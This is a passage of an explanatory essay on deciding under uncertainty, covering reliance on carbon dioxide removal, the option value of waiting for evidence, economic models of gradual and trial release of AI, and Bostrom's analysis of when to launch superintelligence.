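The planner who counted on 500 billion tonnes of removal was not being extreme. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change projects that people will need to remove between 100 and 1,000 billion tonnes this century, a range that Sloot and Bostrom (2024), in *The role of framing in public support for direct air capture*, quote. If people manage only one fifth of the planned 500 billion, they remove 100 billion and leave 400 billion in the air. The Panel's best estimate is that every 1,000 billion tonnes warms the planet by 0.45°C, so the shortfall adds

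400 ÷ 1,000 × 0.45°C = 0.18°C.

The Panel's likely range for the warming caused by 1,000 billion tonnes is 0.27 to 0.63°C. On that basis, the extra warming would be between 0.11 and 0.25°C. Even the central figure is more than a third of the gap between the 1.5°C and 2°C targets.

The one-fifth delivery rate matches the recent record, but that record is a poor guide to 2070 because it covers only a few years of a very young industry, and one stalled pipeline accounts for much of the shortfall. The record does show that a plan can fail by a wide margin even though the technology works, because companies may build too little of it.

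Heavier reliance on carbon removal would lead to a larger overshoot if the removal failed. *An inter-model assessment of the role of direct air capture* (Realmonte, Drouet and Gambhir) found that governments that assumed large-scale direct air capture and then had to do without it could overshoot their target by up to 0.8°C. McLaren (2020) also counted emission cuts that might not happen because removal was promised, and new emissions that pursuing removal might cause. His highest estimate, quoted in Global Tipping Points' *Carbon dioxide removal* (2023), is 1.4°C of warming beyond the 1.5°C target. He built it from plausible worst cases, so it is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

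### Planning as if removal will fail

Anderson and Peters would let governments research carbon removal and perhaps use it, but want them to plan emission cuts on the premise that it "will not work at scale", because one mistake would be much worse than the other. If governments cut emissions less and removal works as well as it does in the models, warming exceeds the target slightly and temporarily. If removal fails, warming could approach the 4°C that people feared before the Paris Agreement of 2015. If governments instead cut deeply and removal works, they can use it to aim for a lower temperature. Costanza and colleagues used the same reasoning to defend sceptical policy.

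Klaus Lackner, a pioneer of direct air capture, and several colleagues objected in a letter that Geoengineering Monitor's *Responses to* (2016) reprints with the reply. They thought that calling carbon removal an unjust gamble would sideline an option the world needs, since the remaining carbon budget was already very small. They also saw no evidence that faith in removal had delayed emission cuts. They argued that countries were failing to cut emissions because each hoped to benefit from the others' efforts, and that abandoning removal would not change this. Removal might even suffer less from this problem, they suggested, because it requires money rather than changes in behaviour. They compared it to a life-preserver, which is worth throwing to a drowning person even if it may not save them.

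Anderson and Peters answered that relying on future removal is more like letting someone jump into a raging torrent because we may one day invent a way to rescue them. Their comparison fits the emissions that people could still prevent, while the life-preserver comparison fits the carbon dioxide already in the air.

Their answer on whether carbon removal delays emissions cuts was weaker. They pointed out that scenarios with removal include much more fossil fuel use than scenarios without it. This shows what a planner seeking the cheapest path would do, but it doesn't show that any government has cut emissions less because it was counting on removal.

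Their premise also isn't useful for deciding how much to spend on removal, though it is useful for deciding how fast to cut emissions. Scientists expect warming to pass 1.5°C within about a decade, as Carbon Brief's *The current state of carbon dioxide removal around the world* explains, and after that only large-scale removal could bring the temperature back down. A government that assumed removal would fail would have to give up on the 1.5°C target, and would have little reason to build the machines that might prove it wrong.

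Even a small chance that carbon removal will fail can justify much faster emissions cuts. Carbon Brief's *Emissions should fall twice as fast in case negative emissions fail* describes a model in which planners try to keep warming to 1.75°C. Emissions fall by 30 per cent by 2030 if the planners are certain that removal will be available, but by 70 per cent if they allow a 10 per cent chance that it won't be. A cut that steep in one decade may never have been realistic, and emissions have kept growing. But the result shows that the slower cuts in the usual scenarios depend largely on ignoring a small chance of failure.

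### People who cannot refuse the risk

In *Climate dreaming*, the philosopher Henry Shue objects to the gamble even if the odds are good. He imagines someone offering you £750 to hold a revolver to a sleeping person's head and pull the trigger. Only one of the six chambers is loaded, so you will probably win the money. The offer is still outrageous, because you collect the winnings while the sleeper bears the risk. The sleeper also has far more to lose than you have to gain, has not agreed to take part, and could never be adequately compensated.

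Shue thinks that affluent people who put off cutting emissions are making the same kind of bet. They save some money and effort, and if carbon removal fails, people not yet born will suffer the consequences. He adds that future people could lose even if the technology works. If the energy crops it depends on need one or two times India's land and water, food prices may rise beyond what the poorest can pay. The poorest might then have to choose between hunger caused by removal and hunger caused by climate change.

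Shue also denies that any form of carbon dioxide removal can buy time. Taking the gas out of the air decades later would not refreeze an ice sheet that had begun to collapse. Two studies in 2014 concluded that the West Antarctic ice sheet had probably already started an irreversible retreat, which would raise the sea by about three metres over the coming centuries. The Totten Glacier in East Antarctica holds back enough ice to raise it another three and a half metres, and warm water has reached the floating ice in front of the glacier. When scientists understand how such a danger would come about and can see the conditions for it building up, Shue would require action even if they cannot give a probability, provided that the cost is not excessive.

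This part of his argument is the hardest for supporters of delay to answer, because better machines would not help. Letting the temperature rise above the target and then bringing it down may lead to the same final temperature as early cuts, but with higher seas.

The revolver comparison is more open to dispute. It assumes that the person who takes the bet gains little, which is true of a rich country that could easily cut emissions more. It fits a poor country less well, since burning more fuel for a while may help lift people out of extreme poverty. Lenzi raises this possibility, and also points out that carbon removal could leave future people with less warming than emission cuts alone, so refusing to develop it would also put them at risk. Shue could accept this, because he objects to removal as a substitute for cuts and does not fault scientists for exploring every option.

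### Research, reliance and delay

People can research a technical fix, count on it in a plan, or cite it as a reason to put off something they could do now. These uses are easy to confuse, but requiring "proof that carbon removal works" for all three would be too strict for research and too lax for justifying delay.

| Use | What its supporters must show | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Removal might work, and the tests would do little harm | A credible mechanism |
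| Counting on it | People will remove and store a stated net amount by a stated date | Measured results that support that amount |
| Delaying cuts | All of that, and that the wait will do no lasting damage | Close to certainty if the damage would be irreversible |

Research needs the least evidence because little is lost if an experiment fails, and even a failure produces knowledge. Lackner and his critics both support research. Some tests would still need closer examination, such as adding iron to the ocean to feed plankton, which is under an international moratorium because of its possible ecological effects.

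It is hard to avoid counting on some removal. Farming, aviation and heavy industry will probably go on emitting for a long time, and The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal lists balancing such emissions as one of removal's main tasks. The evidence should determine how much removal a plan includes. The planner from 2016 could have counted on 100 billion tonnes instead of 500 billion, and emissions would then have had to reach zero in 35 years rather than 55. The planner could have raised the figure as projects removed more carbon dioxide. If projects removed the full 500 billion tonnes after all, the planet would be about 0.18°C cooler than planned.

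Someone also has to pay for carbon removal. Most methods could cost more than $200 a tonne, and at that price removing 500 billion tonnes would cost $100 trillion. The people who are to pay have not agreed to do so, and many are not yet born. Microsoft alone has bought 82 per cent of the engineered removal on the voluntary market, and Edwards and colleagues report that it recently adjusted the pace of its purchases. A plan that relies on removal can therefore fail for lack of buyers even if the technology works.

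Delay needs the strongest evidence because the argument for it depends on four conditions. Removal must work at the required scale, later governments must pay for it, the carbon must stay in storage, and the extra warming in the meantime must do no permanent harm. If each condition has a 95 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that at least one fails is about 19 per cent. Suppose waiting brings a benefit of 1 if all four hold and a loss of 19 if any fails. By the earlier formula, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below 1/(1 + 19), or 5 per cent.

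In 2023 the chief executive of Occidental, an American oil company, said that carbon capture and removal give the industry "a license to continue to operate" for another 60 to 80 years, according to The New Republic's *Carbon Capture Won't Save Us Anytime Soon*. Occidental may be right to build and test the machines, but the evidence needed to justify a test plant is far from enough to justify 80 more years of oil.

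*Fair carbon removal obligations under climate response uncertainty* reports an argument by Stuart-Smith and colleagues (2023) that national policies based on scenarios with large amounts of carbon removal may violate key provisions of international law. No court has adopted this argument, but it is consistent with the International Court of Justice's view that a state must not disregard plausible signs of risk.

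### Does the promise of removal weaken emission cuts?

Much of the worry about delay rests on the assumption that carbon removal would lead people to cut emissions less. Researchers call this effect mitigation deterrence or, borrowing a term from insurance, moral hazard. Carton, Hougaard and colleagues (2023) reviewed the literature in *Is Carbon Removal Delaying Emission Reductions?* and found that researchers widely recognise the effect in modelled scenarios but disagree about whether it occurs in the real world. Their conclusions depend largely on whether they study individuals or political and economic structures.

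Studies of individuals have mostly found small effects. Ford School's *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy* (2022) describes two American experiments in which some participants read about removal, with or without information on the damage climate change causes. Reading about removal had very little or no effect on how threatening participants found climate change or their support for emission cuts.

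Merk and Wagner's *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement* measured people's behavior rather than their survey answers. They ran Facebook advertisements for a large American environmental group, reaching about 340,000 users in three experiments. In one experiment, about 91,000 users with an interest in the environment saw an invitation to sign up for the group's newsletter. Some saw a message about cutting emissions, and others saw one of two messages about carbon removal or about reflecting sunlight. One of the removal messages presented it as a way to limit climate change without cutting emissions, and the other warned readers not to let it distract them from cuts.

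| Share who signed up | Message about cuts | Removal instead of cuts | Warning about removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 2.06% | 1.17% | 1.32% |
| Moderates | 1.34% | 0.64% | 0.57% |
| Conservatives | 0.75% | 0.53% | 0.53% |

Sign-ups among liberals and moderates fell by a third to three fifths. The difference among conservatives could easily have been due to chance. When the researchers instead asked roughly 82,000 other users to "like" the group's page, most of the differences were smaller and the pattern was inconsistent. Across all three experiments, they found little or no support for the feared effect or its opposite.

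The newsletter result is ambiguous evidence of deterrence. The message that presented removal as an alternative asked people to support work on removal, so those who ignored it may have been keener on emission cuts than those who signed up. The warning asked for support for cuts and did just as badly, perhaps because it was longer or more confusing. A click on Facebook is also a very small commitment.

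Sloot and Bostrom surveyed 2,891 Americans, mainly to test how different descriptions affected support for direct air capture, and found weak effects. Respondents who worried more about climate change tended to support the technology more, but they also tended to expect more strongly that it would prolong the use of fossil fuels. Many specialists share that expectation. *Carbon removal experts* (Hiar 2024) reports a survey in which researchers who study removal said it could discourage efforts to prevent emissions.

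These experiments make it unlikely that ordinary people turn against emission cuts as soon as they hear about removal. As Lenzi points out, they provide much less evidence about the ministers and companies who decide how much to emit. A finance minister who reads that removal will make the target cheaper to meet has a motive to delay cuts that a Facebook user does not. Nobody can run a controlled experiment on how governments respond to the promise of removal, and they were already slow to cut emissions before removal became prominent, so it is hard to know how much of the delay to blame on that promise.

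Governments can protect emission cuts without first settling whether promises of carbon removal deter them. Ampah, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling carbon removal without delaying emission reductions*, suggest setting separate, simultaneous requirements for emission cuts and near-term removal. A country with a single target of 100 million tonnes could promise 60 million of removal and cut only 40 million. If it had to cut 80 million and remove 20 million, promising more removal would not excuse it from any cuts. Separate targets would be less flexible if removal became cheap, but governments could revise them, so moderate evidence of deterrence is enough to justify them.

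### Solar panels and batteries

The falling cost of solar power is a much better example for technological optimists than carbon removal. Rupert Way and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition*, collected 2,905 projections of how fast that cost would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6 per cent a year and none reached 6 per cent, but the cost actually fell by about 15 per cent a year. Over ten years, that is a fall of about 80 per cent, compared with about 23 per cent under the average projection. Battery packs for electric cars have also become cheaper faster than most forecasts predicted, with prices falling about 90 per cent since 2010.

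Optimists can argue that pessimists about removal are making the same serious mistake as a planner who assumed in 2010 that solar power would stay expensive. The price of solar panels has fallen by roughly 20 per cent each time total production has doubled. Engineered removal would have to double almost eleven times to grow from 2 million to 3.5 billion tonnes a year. If its cost also fell by 20 per cent with each doubling, a method that costs $1,000 a tonne today would fall to about $92. The growth has precedents too. Edwards and colleagues calculate that engineered removal would reach 1.1 billion tonnes a year in 2045 if it grew as solar power did from 2004, and 3.4 billion in 2037 if it grew as electric car sales did from 2008.

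Solar forecasters were predicting the price of a product that already worked. Solar panels had powered satellites since the 1950s, and anyone who bought one got electricity from it. Manufacturers could sell panels to people in remote places, then to subsidised households, and finally to power companies, improving them at each stage. By contrast, someone who pays for carbon removal gets only a certificate, so demand depends on voluntary buyers or on governments that require or subsidise removal.

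Factories make solar panels and battery cells by the million, which gives engineers many chances to find cheaper ways of making them. Direct air capture might develop in the same way if its machines are small and standardised. It would still need up to 300 exajoules of energy a year by 2100 in the scenarios of Realmonte and colleagues, more than half of what the whole world used in 2013. Power stations that burn crops and bury the carbon are large projects that depend on local geology, pipelines and farmland. Their costs could rise with scale as companies use up the best sites. Anderson and Peters noted that, after two decades of work, it had proved difficult to show that carbon capture at power stations was viable, even with ordinary fossil fuels.

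Solar power and batteries are also examples chosen after they had succeeded. A fair test of technological forecasts would include technologies that fell short, such as engineered carbon removal, which was predicted to grow eleven-fold by 2025. Forecasters were too pessimistic about solar power and too optimistic about carbon removal, so their past errors don't justify raising every forecast.

Optimists still have a strong argument for spending money on carbon removal now. Solar power became cheap partly because Germany and other countries bought panels when they were expensive. If governments had waited for proof that prices would fall, they might never have fallen. The same may be true of direct air capture, so governments that assume it will fail could help cause its failure. But governments can buy removal early without counting on its success to justify emitting more.

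Cheap solar power also makes it easier to cut emissions in the first place. Grant, Hawkes and colleagues found in *The impact of cost reductions in renewables* that falling solar and wind costs reduced the value of carbon capture and storage in their model by 15 to 96 per cent, depending on the part of the energy system. An optimist who expects solar power and batteries to keep getting cheaper therefore has less reason to wait for carbon removal.

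## When waiting for evidence pays

A government can often put off a decision about a technology until next year, and by then it may know more. The threshold formula, B/(B + H), compares going ahead with never going ahead. If the government can wait, an irreversible step has to pass a harder test, because it must also be better than taking the same step later with more evidence.

Arrow and Fisher (1974) made this argument about environmental damage in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Claude Henry published much the same result that year. Fisher (1997) gives a simple version in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. An owner can develop a tract of wild land now, or leave it wild for one period and then decide, but she can't restore the land once she has developed it. If she uses only today's best guess of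 the later benefits, she undervalues waiting, because she ignores that she will know more by then. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have made this mistake.

### Building now or a period later

Suppose a technology is safe with probability 0.9. If it is safe, it yields 10 in each of two periods. If it isn't, building it costs 150, whenever that happens. Building now has an expected value of

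0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 150 = +3,

which is better than never building. But suppose research will reveal the truth before the second period. A government that waits and builds only if the technology is safe can expect

0.9 × 10 = +9.

Waiting loses 10 if the technology is safe, but it avoids the loss of 150 if it isn't.

If the research would reveal nothing, the government would face the same odds in the second period with only one period of benefits left. Building then would be worth 9 − 15 = −6, so the government wouldn't build, and waiting would be worth nothing. Building now would again be the best choice. Option value is the amount that learning adds to the value of waiting, which here is 9 − 0 = 9. The result doesn't depend on risk aversion, because the calculation uses only expected values.

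| Harm if unsafe | Build now | Wait and learn | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +13 | +9 | Build now |
| 90 | +9 | +9 | Equal |
| 150 | +3 | +9 | Wait |
| 250 | −7 | +9 | Wait |

Waiting is better than building now once the harm exceeds 90. Between 90 and 180, building now is still better than never building, so a government that didn't consider waiting would build too soon.

The possibility of learning also raises the standard of proof. With a harm of 150, a government that compares building now with never building would accept a probability of harm up to 20/170, or about 12 per cent. If it compares building now with waiting, it would accept only 10/160, or about 6 per cent. The formula is still B/(B + H), but B is now only the benefit that people lose while they wait. If the research took a tenth as long, people would lose only 1 by waiting, and the limit would fall to 1/151, or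 about 0.7 per cent.

Research is seldom certain to find the truth. Suppose it never raises a false alarm but may miss a real danger, and the government builds in the second period if the research finds nothing. Waiting is then better than building now only if the research would catch more than 60 per cent of real dangers. In the example, a moratorium without any research would lose 3 and gain nothing. People who ask for a delay therefore have a burden of proof too. They have to show that somebody will probably learn enough in the meantime, though they don't have to show that the technology is dangerous.

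The case for waiting also depends on the harm being irreversible. If an unsafe technology did damage of 75 in each period, and the government could shut it down after the first, building now would be worth 18 − 7.5 = 10.5, more than the 9 from waiting.

### Money sunk in prevention

An irreversible step need not be dangerous. It may only commit money that the investor can't get back. Treich (2000), in *Décision séquentielle et Principe de Précaution*, gives the example of a project, such as a dam, that costs 500 and yields 200 at once, then either 1,000 or nothing a year later, with equal probability. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, investing today is worth about 155, while waiting to see whether the project will pay is worth about 227.

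Prevention can also require spending that can't be recovered. A power company that installs equipment to clean its smoke can't get its money back if the smoke turns out to be harmless. In Pindyck (2001), *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, lasting pollution and unrecoverable spending "work in opposite directions", because the first is a reason to act early and the second is a reason to wait.

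Pindyck imagines a policy that costs $2 billion and stops emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton does $20 of damage for every year it stays in the environment, and 2 per cent of the pollution disappears each year. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, the policy prevents $2.5 billion of damage, so adopting it now passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But in ten years the government will learn whether the damage is really $10 or $30 a ton, and at $10 the policy wouldn't be worth its cost. Waiting until then is worth $87 million more than adopting the policy now.

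If only 1 per cent of the pollution disappears each year, acting now is better than waiting by $162 million. Pindyck puts the figure for greenhouse gases nearer 0.5 per cent, which would raise the advantage to about $330 million. The costs in this example are invented, so it isn't a guide to how fast governments should cut emissions. But it shows that the choice between acting now and waiting can depend on how long the pollution lasts, even if the best guess about the damage per ton stays the same.

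Less intuitively, a worse worst case can favour waiting. If the damage will turn out to be either nothing or $40 a ton, instead of $10 or $30, the average is still $20, but the advantage of waiting rises from $87 million to $506 million. The government would adopt the policy in the bad case anyway, so the benefit of waiting is the chance to avoid wasting $2 billion in the good case. However, Pindyck assumes that damage rises in proportion to the amount of pollution. If ten more years of emissions could push an ice sheet past the point of collapse, the worst case would matter much more.

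### What expected learning does to caution today

Often the choice is how much of something to use, and people can use a little less while scientists investigate. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, compare two societies that face the same risk from a substance that may prove toxic as it builds up. Only one society expects to learn more about the danger, and the authors ask whether it should use less of the substance now.

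The prospect of learning more has two opposing effects on how much people use a technology today. Better information will let them match their later use to the danger, so they can expect to be better off and have less reason to hold back now. But their later exposure will depend on news that hasn't arrived yet, which makes their future less certain. Prudent people set something aside for an uncertain future, which here means using less now.

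Which effect is larger depends on how people value consumption. Let v be the value of consuming an amount x. Economists measure risk aversion as A = −v″/v′ and prudence, the tendency to save more when the future is uncertain, as P = −v‴/v″. Gollier and colleagues found that expected learning justifies more caution today only if P is at least 2A. In the most common family of value functions, A = γ/x and P = (γ + 1)/x, so the condition is

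γ + 1 ≥ 2γ, or γ ≤ 1.

γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. An extra dollar is worth about 71 per cent as much to somebody twice as rich if γ is 0.5, half as much if γ is 1, and a quarter as much if γ is 2.

In a numerical example with γ at 0.5, a study could shift the odds of serious harm from 50:50 to 70:30 in either direction. The prospect of that study cuts the best level of use today from 10 to 4. If people also can't remove the substance faster than it decays, the best level falls below 2. With γ at 2 and no such limit on removal, the prospect of the study raises the best level of use today.

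Published estimates of γ run from 0.1 to 100, so the condition may well fail. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) reply in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that the condition is sufficient but not necessary where choices are irreversible, so learning can justify caution even if γ is above 1. One of the simulations by Gollier and colleagues partly supports them. With γ at 1, expected learning doesn't change how much people should use today if they can undo the build-up, but if they can't, they should use less today when they expect good enough information. The expectation that scientists will soon know more is therefore a weak argument for caution on its own, but a stronger one when today's choice can't be undone.

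### Adopting a technology gradually

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology such as advanced AI. In their model, each of many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may eventually cause a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors using it will be unable to switch back, and the damage they continue to cause will grow with the technology's capabilities. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming.

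In their numerical example, the initial chance that the technology is disastrous is 20 per cent, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. If no disaster occurs, the estimated chance that the technology is disastrous falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years and 3 per cent after 40. Each sector that is using the technology when disaster strikes has a 50 per cent chance of being unable to switch back. The damage ranges from one to five times the value of a sector's output.

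A sector should switch when its immediate gain in output is larger than the expected loss, which is

chance of a disaster now × chance of being unable to switch back × cost of being stuck.

Sectors where the technology could do the least damage pass this test first, and the others should wait until a disaster looks less likely. Adoption should therefore be gradual. It should also speed up over time, because people can accept roughly twice as much potential damage each time the estimated chance of disaster halves.

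Suppose the old technology grows by 2 per cent a year. The formula of Acemoglu and Lensman gives roughly these dates for two versions of the new one:

| Years until | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| The first sectors switch | 18 | 9 |
| Half have switched | 35 | 47 |
| All have switched | 43 | 59 |

The economy starts adopting the faster-growing technology earlier, because it soon becomes clearly better than the old one, but takes about 16 years longer to adopt it fully. One reason is that the damage grows along with the technology. At the 4 per cent discount rate in the example, damage that starts at $1 a year has a present value of 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or about $71, if it grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and $500 if it grows by 3.8 per cent. The other reason is that most of the benefits of a fast-growing technology lie far in the future, so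 a short delay loses only a small part of them.

These long delays depend heavily on the assumptions. The growth rate of 3.8 per cent is very close to the discount rate of 4 per cent, which makes distant damage count for a great deal. The *Online Appendix* (2024) to the published version shows that the conclusion about faster growth reverses if the damage is a fixed amount. Faster growth then calls for faster adoption, and adoption is much quicker in both cases. Acemoglu and Lensman think that many dangers of AI do grow with its capabilities. That seems right for disinformation and cyberattacks, although better AI may also improve the defences against them. They accept that faster adoption could be best if rules could prevent misuse. Their model also counts lost output as the only harm of delay and leaves out any lives the technology would have saved.

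They expect private firms to switch too early, because firms bear only part of the damage. One remedy they suggest is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date and let firms in other sectors decide for themselves.

Acemoglu and Lensman's least realistic assumption is that people learn at the same speed however few sectors use the technology. With the slower version in the table, nobody uses it for the first 18 years, yet the absence of a disaster in that time still reduces the estimated danger from 20 to about 9 per cent. They defend the assumption by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is in full use. But if nobody is using it, the absence of a disaster is weak evidence that it is safe.

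### Harms that people discover only through use

Gans (2024) reverses that assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. In his main model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology. If nobody adopts it, no harm can be discovered, so waiting has no option value.

Suppose a technology yields 10 a period if it is safe and loses 100 a period if it isn't, and the government can withdraw it at any time. If using it would teach nothing, it would be worth using only if the chance of harm were below 10/110, or about 9 per cent. Now suppose one period of full use would reveal the truth. The government could try the technology for a period and keep it only if it proved safe. If p is the chance of harm, this is worth

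(1 − p) × 20 − p × 100,

which is positive if p is below 20/120, or about 17 per cent. Between 9 and 17 per cent, a government that expects to lose by the first period should still go ahead, because of what it will learn.

Whether to wait is less clear when adoption is irreversible. Gans found that a government that thinks the technology is probably worth having should adopt it more slowly, to avoid being stuck with a mistake. A more pessimistic government, which would otherwise refuse the technology, may have reason to allow a little use to learn about it, unless laboratory research can supply the same evidence.

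Laboratory tests can make a technology look safer or more dangerous than it is, because they can miss effects that depend on how people respond to the technology and to each other. Gans gives the example of a social media algorithm that seems harmless at first but changes people's behaviour more widely after its release. A short classroom test of an AI tutor, on the other hand, might show that pupils lose motivation but miss better ways of learning that teachers develop later.

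Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, similarly said in an interview that the only way to address AI's risks is to "ship product and learn" (quoted in Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*). That approach can work for a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, but not for a technology that does its damage as soon as anyone builds it.

### Releasing a technology to some people first

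A trial release is a compromise between laboratory testing and full release. Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage policy for AI systems. If the expected harm from a system is small enough, the regulator lets the developer release it to everyone. Otherwise, the developer may release it only to a limited number of users, and after this trial the regulator either approves it for everyone or makes the developer withdraw it.

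They prefer a limit on the number of users to a tax because developers may honestly believe that their systems are safer than the regulator thinks. Suppose each user gains 10, while the regulator expects 20 of harm to other people per user and the developer expects 5. If the developer has to pay for whatever harm occurs, it expects to pay only 5 per user and releases the system to everyone. The regulator could charge for expected harm in advance, but the size of the trial would then depend on what the developer privately believed. If the regulator tried to adjust the charge to those beliefs, developers would pretend to be more worried than they were to pay less. A limit works whatever the developer believes, and even if the developer couldn't afford to pay for the harm.

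In the model, larger trials are more likely to reveal the harm, but each extra user raises the chance of discovery by less than the one before. In one version, that chance is √(n/κ), where n is the number of users in the trial and κ is the number that would make discovery certain. If κ is a million, a trial with 10,000 users has a 10 per cent chance of revealing the harm, and one with 250,000 has a 50 per cent chance. The regulator chooses the trial's size by weighing the value of this information against the harm the trial may do.

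Because the first few users reveal the most, Guerreiro and colleagues find that some trial is worthwhile for any system too risky to release at once. This result also depends on harm rising in proportion to the number of users and ending when the system is withdrawn. Neither condition holds for a gene drive. They would have the regulator approve an irreversible release only if its expected benefits outweigh its expected harm.

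Regulators already use limited releases. More than 50 financial regulators have adopted schemes that let firms test new products on a small number of customers, and the European Union's AI Act provides for similar tests. Guerreiro and colleagues also cite Project Glasswing, a restricted release of the Claude Mythos model that the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026.

### Harms that appear only at full scale

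Some harms may not appear in a small trial. A trading program might do no damage while a thousand people use it, but cause a crash if most investors follow its advice and try to sell at once. Guerreiro and colleagues include financial instability and political polarisation among the possible harms of AI, and both may depend on how many people use the same system.

Their model only partly allows for this difficulty. If κ equals the whole population, only a full release is certain to reveal the harm, but smaller trials still might. Under the square-root rule, a trial on 1 per cent of the population would have a 10 per cent chance of revealing it. But if the trading program is harmless until half of investors use it, no trial on fewer than half of them can reveal the danger.

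A trial that finds no problems is therefore more reassuring the more likely it was to reveal any that existed. Suppose officials put the probability of serious harm at 10 per cent before the trial. If the trial would have revealed such a harm nine times in ten, a clean result lowers their estimate to about 1 per cent. If it would have revealed the harm only one time in ten, the estimate falls only to about 9 per cent. With the mosquito ministry's scores of 100 and 5,000, a clean trial could justify release only if it had more than an 82 per cent chance of revealing a real danger. The developers would have to show that the trial met this standard before its result could count as evidence of safety.

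Regulators can learn more by testing a technology in whole communities instead of on scattered users. If everyone in one town uses an AI tutor, researchers can see how teachers, employers and pupils adapt to each other, even though the town is a tiny part of the country. This works less well for the trading program, because investors everywhere share the same market. The regulator could instead simulate a market in which everybody uses the program, but the simulation might leave out whatever would cause a crash.

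The regulator could also increase the number of users in steps, pausing at each one long enough to see the effects. Going from 1 per cent of investors to 5, 20 and then 60 would still expose people to the crash at the last step, but fewer of them than an immediate full release. The regulator could also cap use at 20 per cent. That would give up some of the benefits, but other investors would keep using other methods, which users could go back to if the program failed. Gans recommends public funding for several different designs of AI for a similar reason. By the time a harm appears, the leading design may be so far ahead that people can't easily switch to a safer one. If a harm appears only at full scale, withdrawal will probably be hardest by then.

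## What delay costs

If a technology would save lives, some people will die while we wait for better evidence about it, and those deaths are irreversible too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written about the danger of human extinction for more than twenty years, now argues that if we count only people alive today, the deaths caused by delay can justify taking very large risks with advanced AI.

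*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Opponents often compare launching it to Russian roulette. Bostrom objects that this treats the present as safe, when about 170,000 people die every day. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Without it, the patient has a small chance of dying each day, and those chances add up. The operation could kill the patient at once, but it could also bring many more healthy years.

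### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. Life expectancy would then be 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If the launch failed, everyone would die at once. If x is the probability of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

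(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

so x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. The earlier formula B/(B + H) gives the same answer, with a benefit of 1,360 extra years and a loss of 40.

The threshold is about 95 per cent for a child with 75 years left and 99.6 per cent for someone with five. It depends much more on what medicine could achieve than on age. If a successful launch added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would fall to 33 per cent. Bostrom calls 1,400 years a conservative figure, because superintelligence might also prevent many accidents and infections. But nobody has yet stopped human ageing, and his calculation assumes that a successful launch would stop it immediately for everyone.

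People may also care less about years in the distant future. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, an expected 40 years count as about 18, and an expected 1,400 count as about 33. Launching then has the higher value only if the risk is below about 44 per cent.

### Waiting for a safer launch

Bostrom next lets people choose the launch date. Safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year, while about one person in 40 dies each year of ordinary causes. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* include these best waiting times, without discounting:

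| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, people should wait eight months and then accept a risk of almost 19 per cent. Waiting usually achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur during the wait if research is slow, and if it is fast, people soon have a much safer system and no reason to wait any longer.

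The eight-month figure changes with the assumptions. Discounting future years at 3 per cent raises it to 2.6 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the best wait is zero. If people also value each extra year less the more years they already have, it is 1.1 years. These changes are small compared with the decades of delay that some opponents of AI want, but the calculations don't include any value for people who are not yet born.

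Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they release it widely, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help them. In one of his scenarios, the risk of catastrophe falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, then at 25 per cent a year for another year, and more slowly after that. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the best pause lasts 1.3 years and cuts it to about 26 per cent. Tests add option value because developers can launch earlier if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing.

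Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they can build such a system, and then be ready to pause before releasing it fully. This would concentrate the delay in the period when it improves safety the most. It would also require developers to contain a system that may already be dangerous, and to stop when they are closest to the reward.

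The best launch date would vary from person to person. Old, sick and poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch, either because they may not live to see a later one or because they have less to lose if it fails. In Bostrom's model, a government that gives priority to the worst off would therefore launch earlier. Grandparents might prefer to wait for their grandchildren's sake, but he points out that young people also care about relatives who are close to death.

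Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. An exemption for national security could move research into military programmes with less outside scrutiny. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI might advance abruptly once it ended. A short moratorium could also turn into a permanent ban. Some past bans have had harmful side effects, but Bostrom does not estimate how likely these outcomes are. His list is more useful for designing a pause than for deciding whether to have one, and he says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

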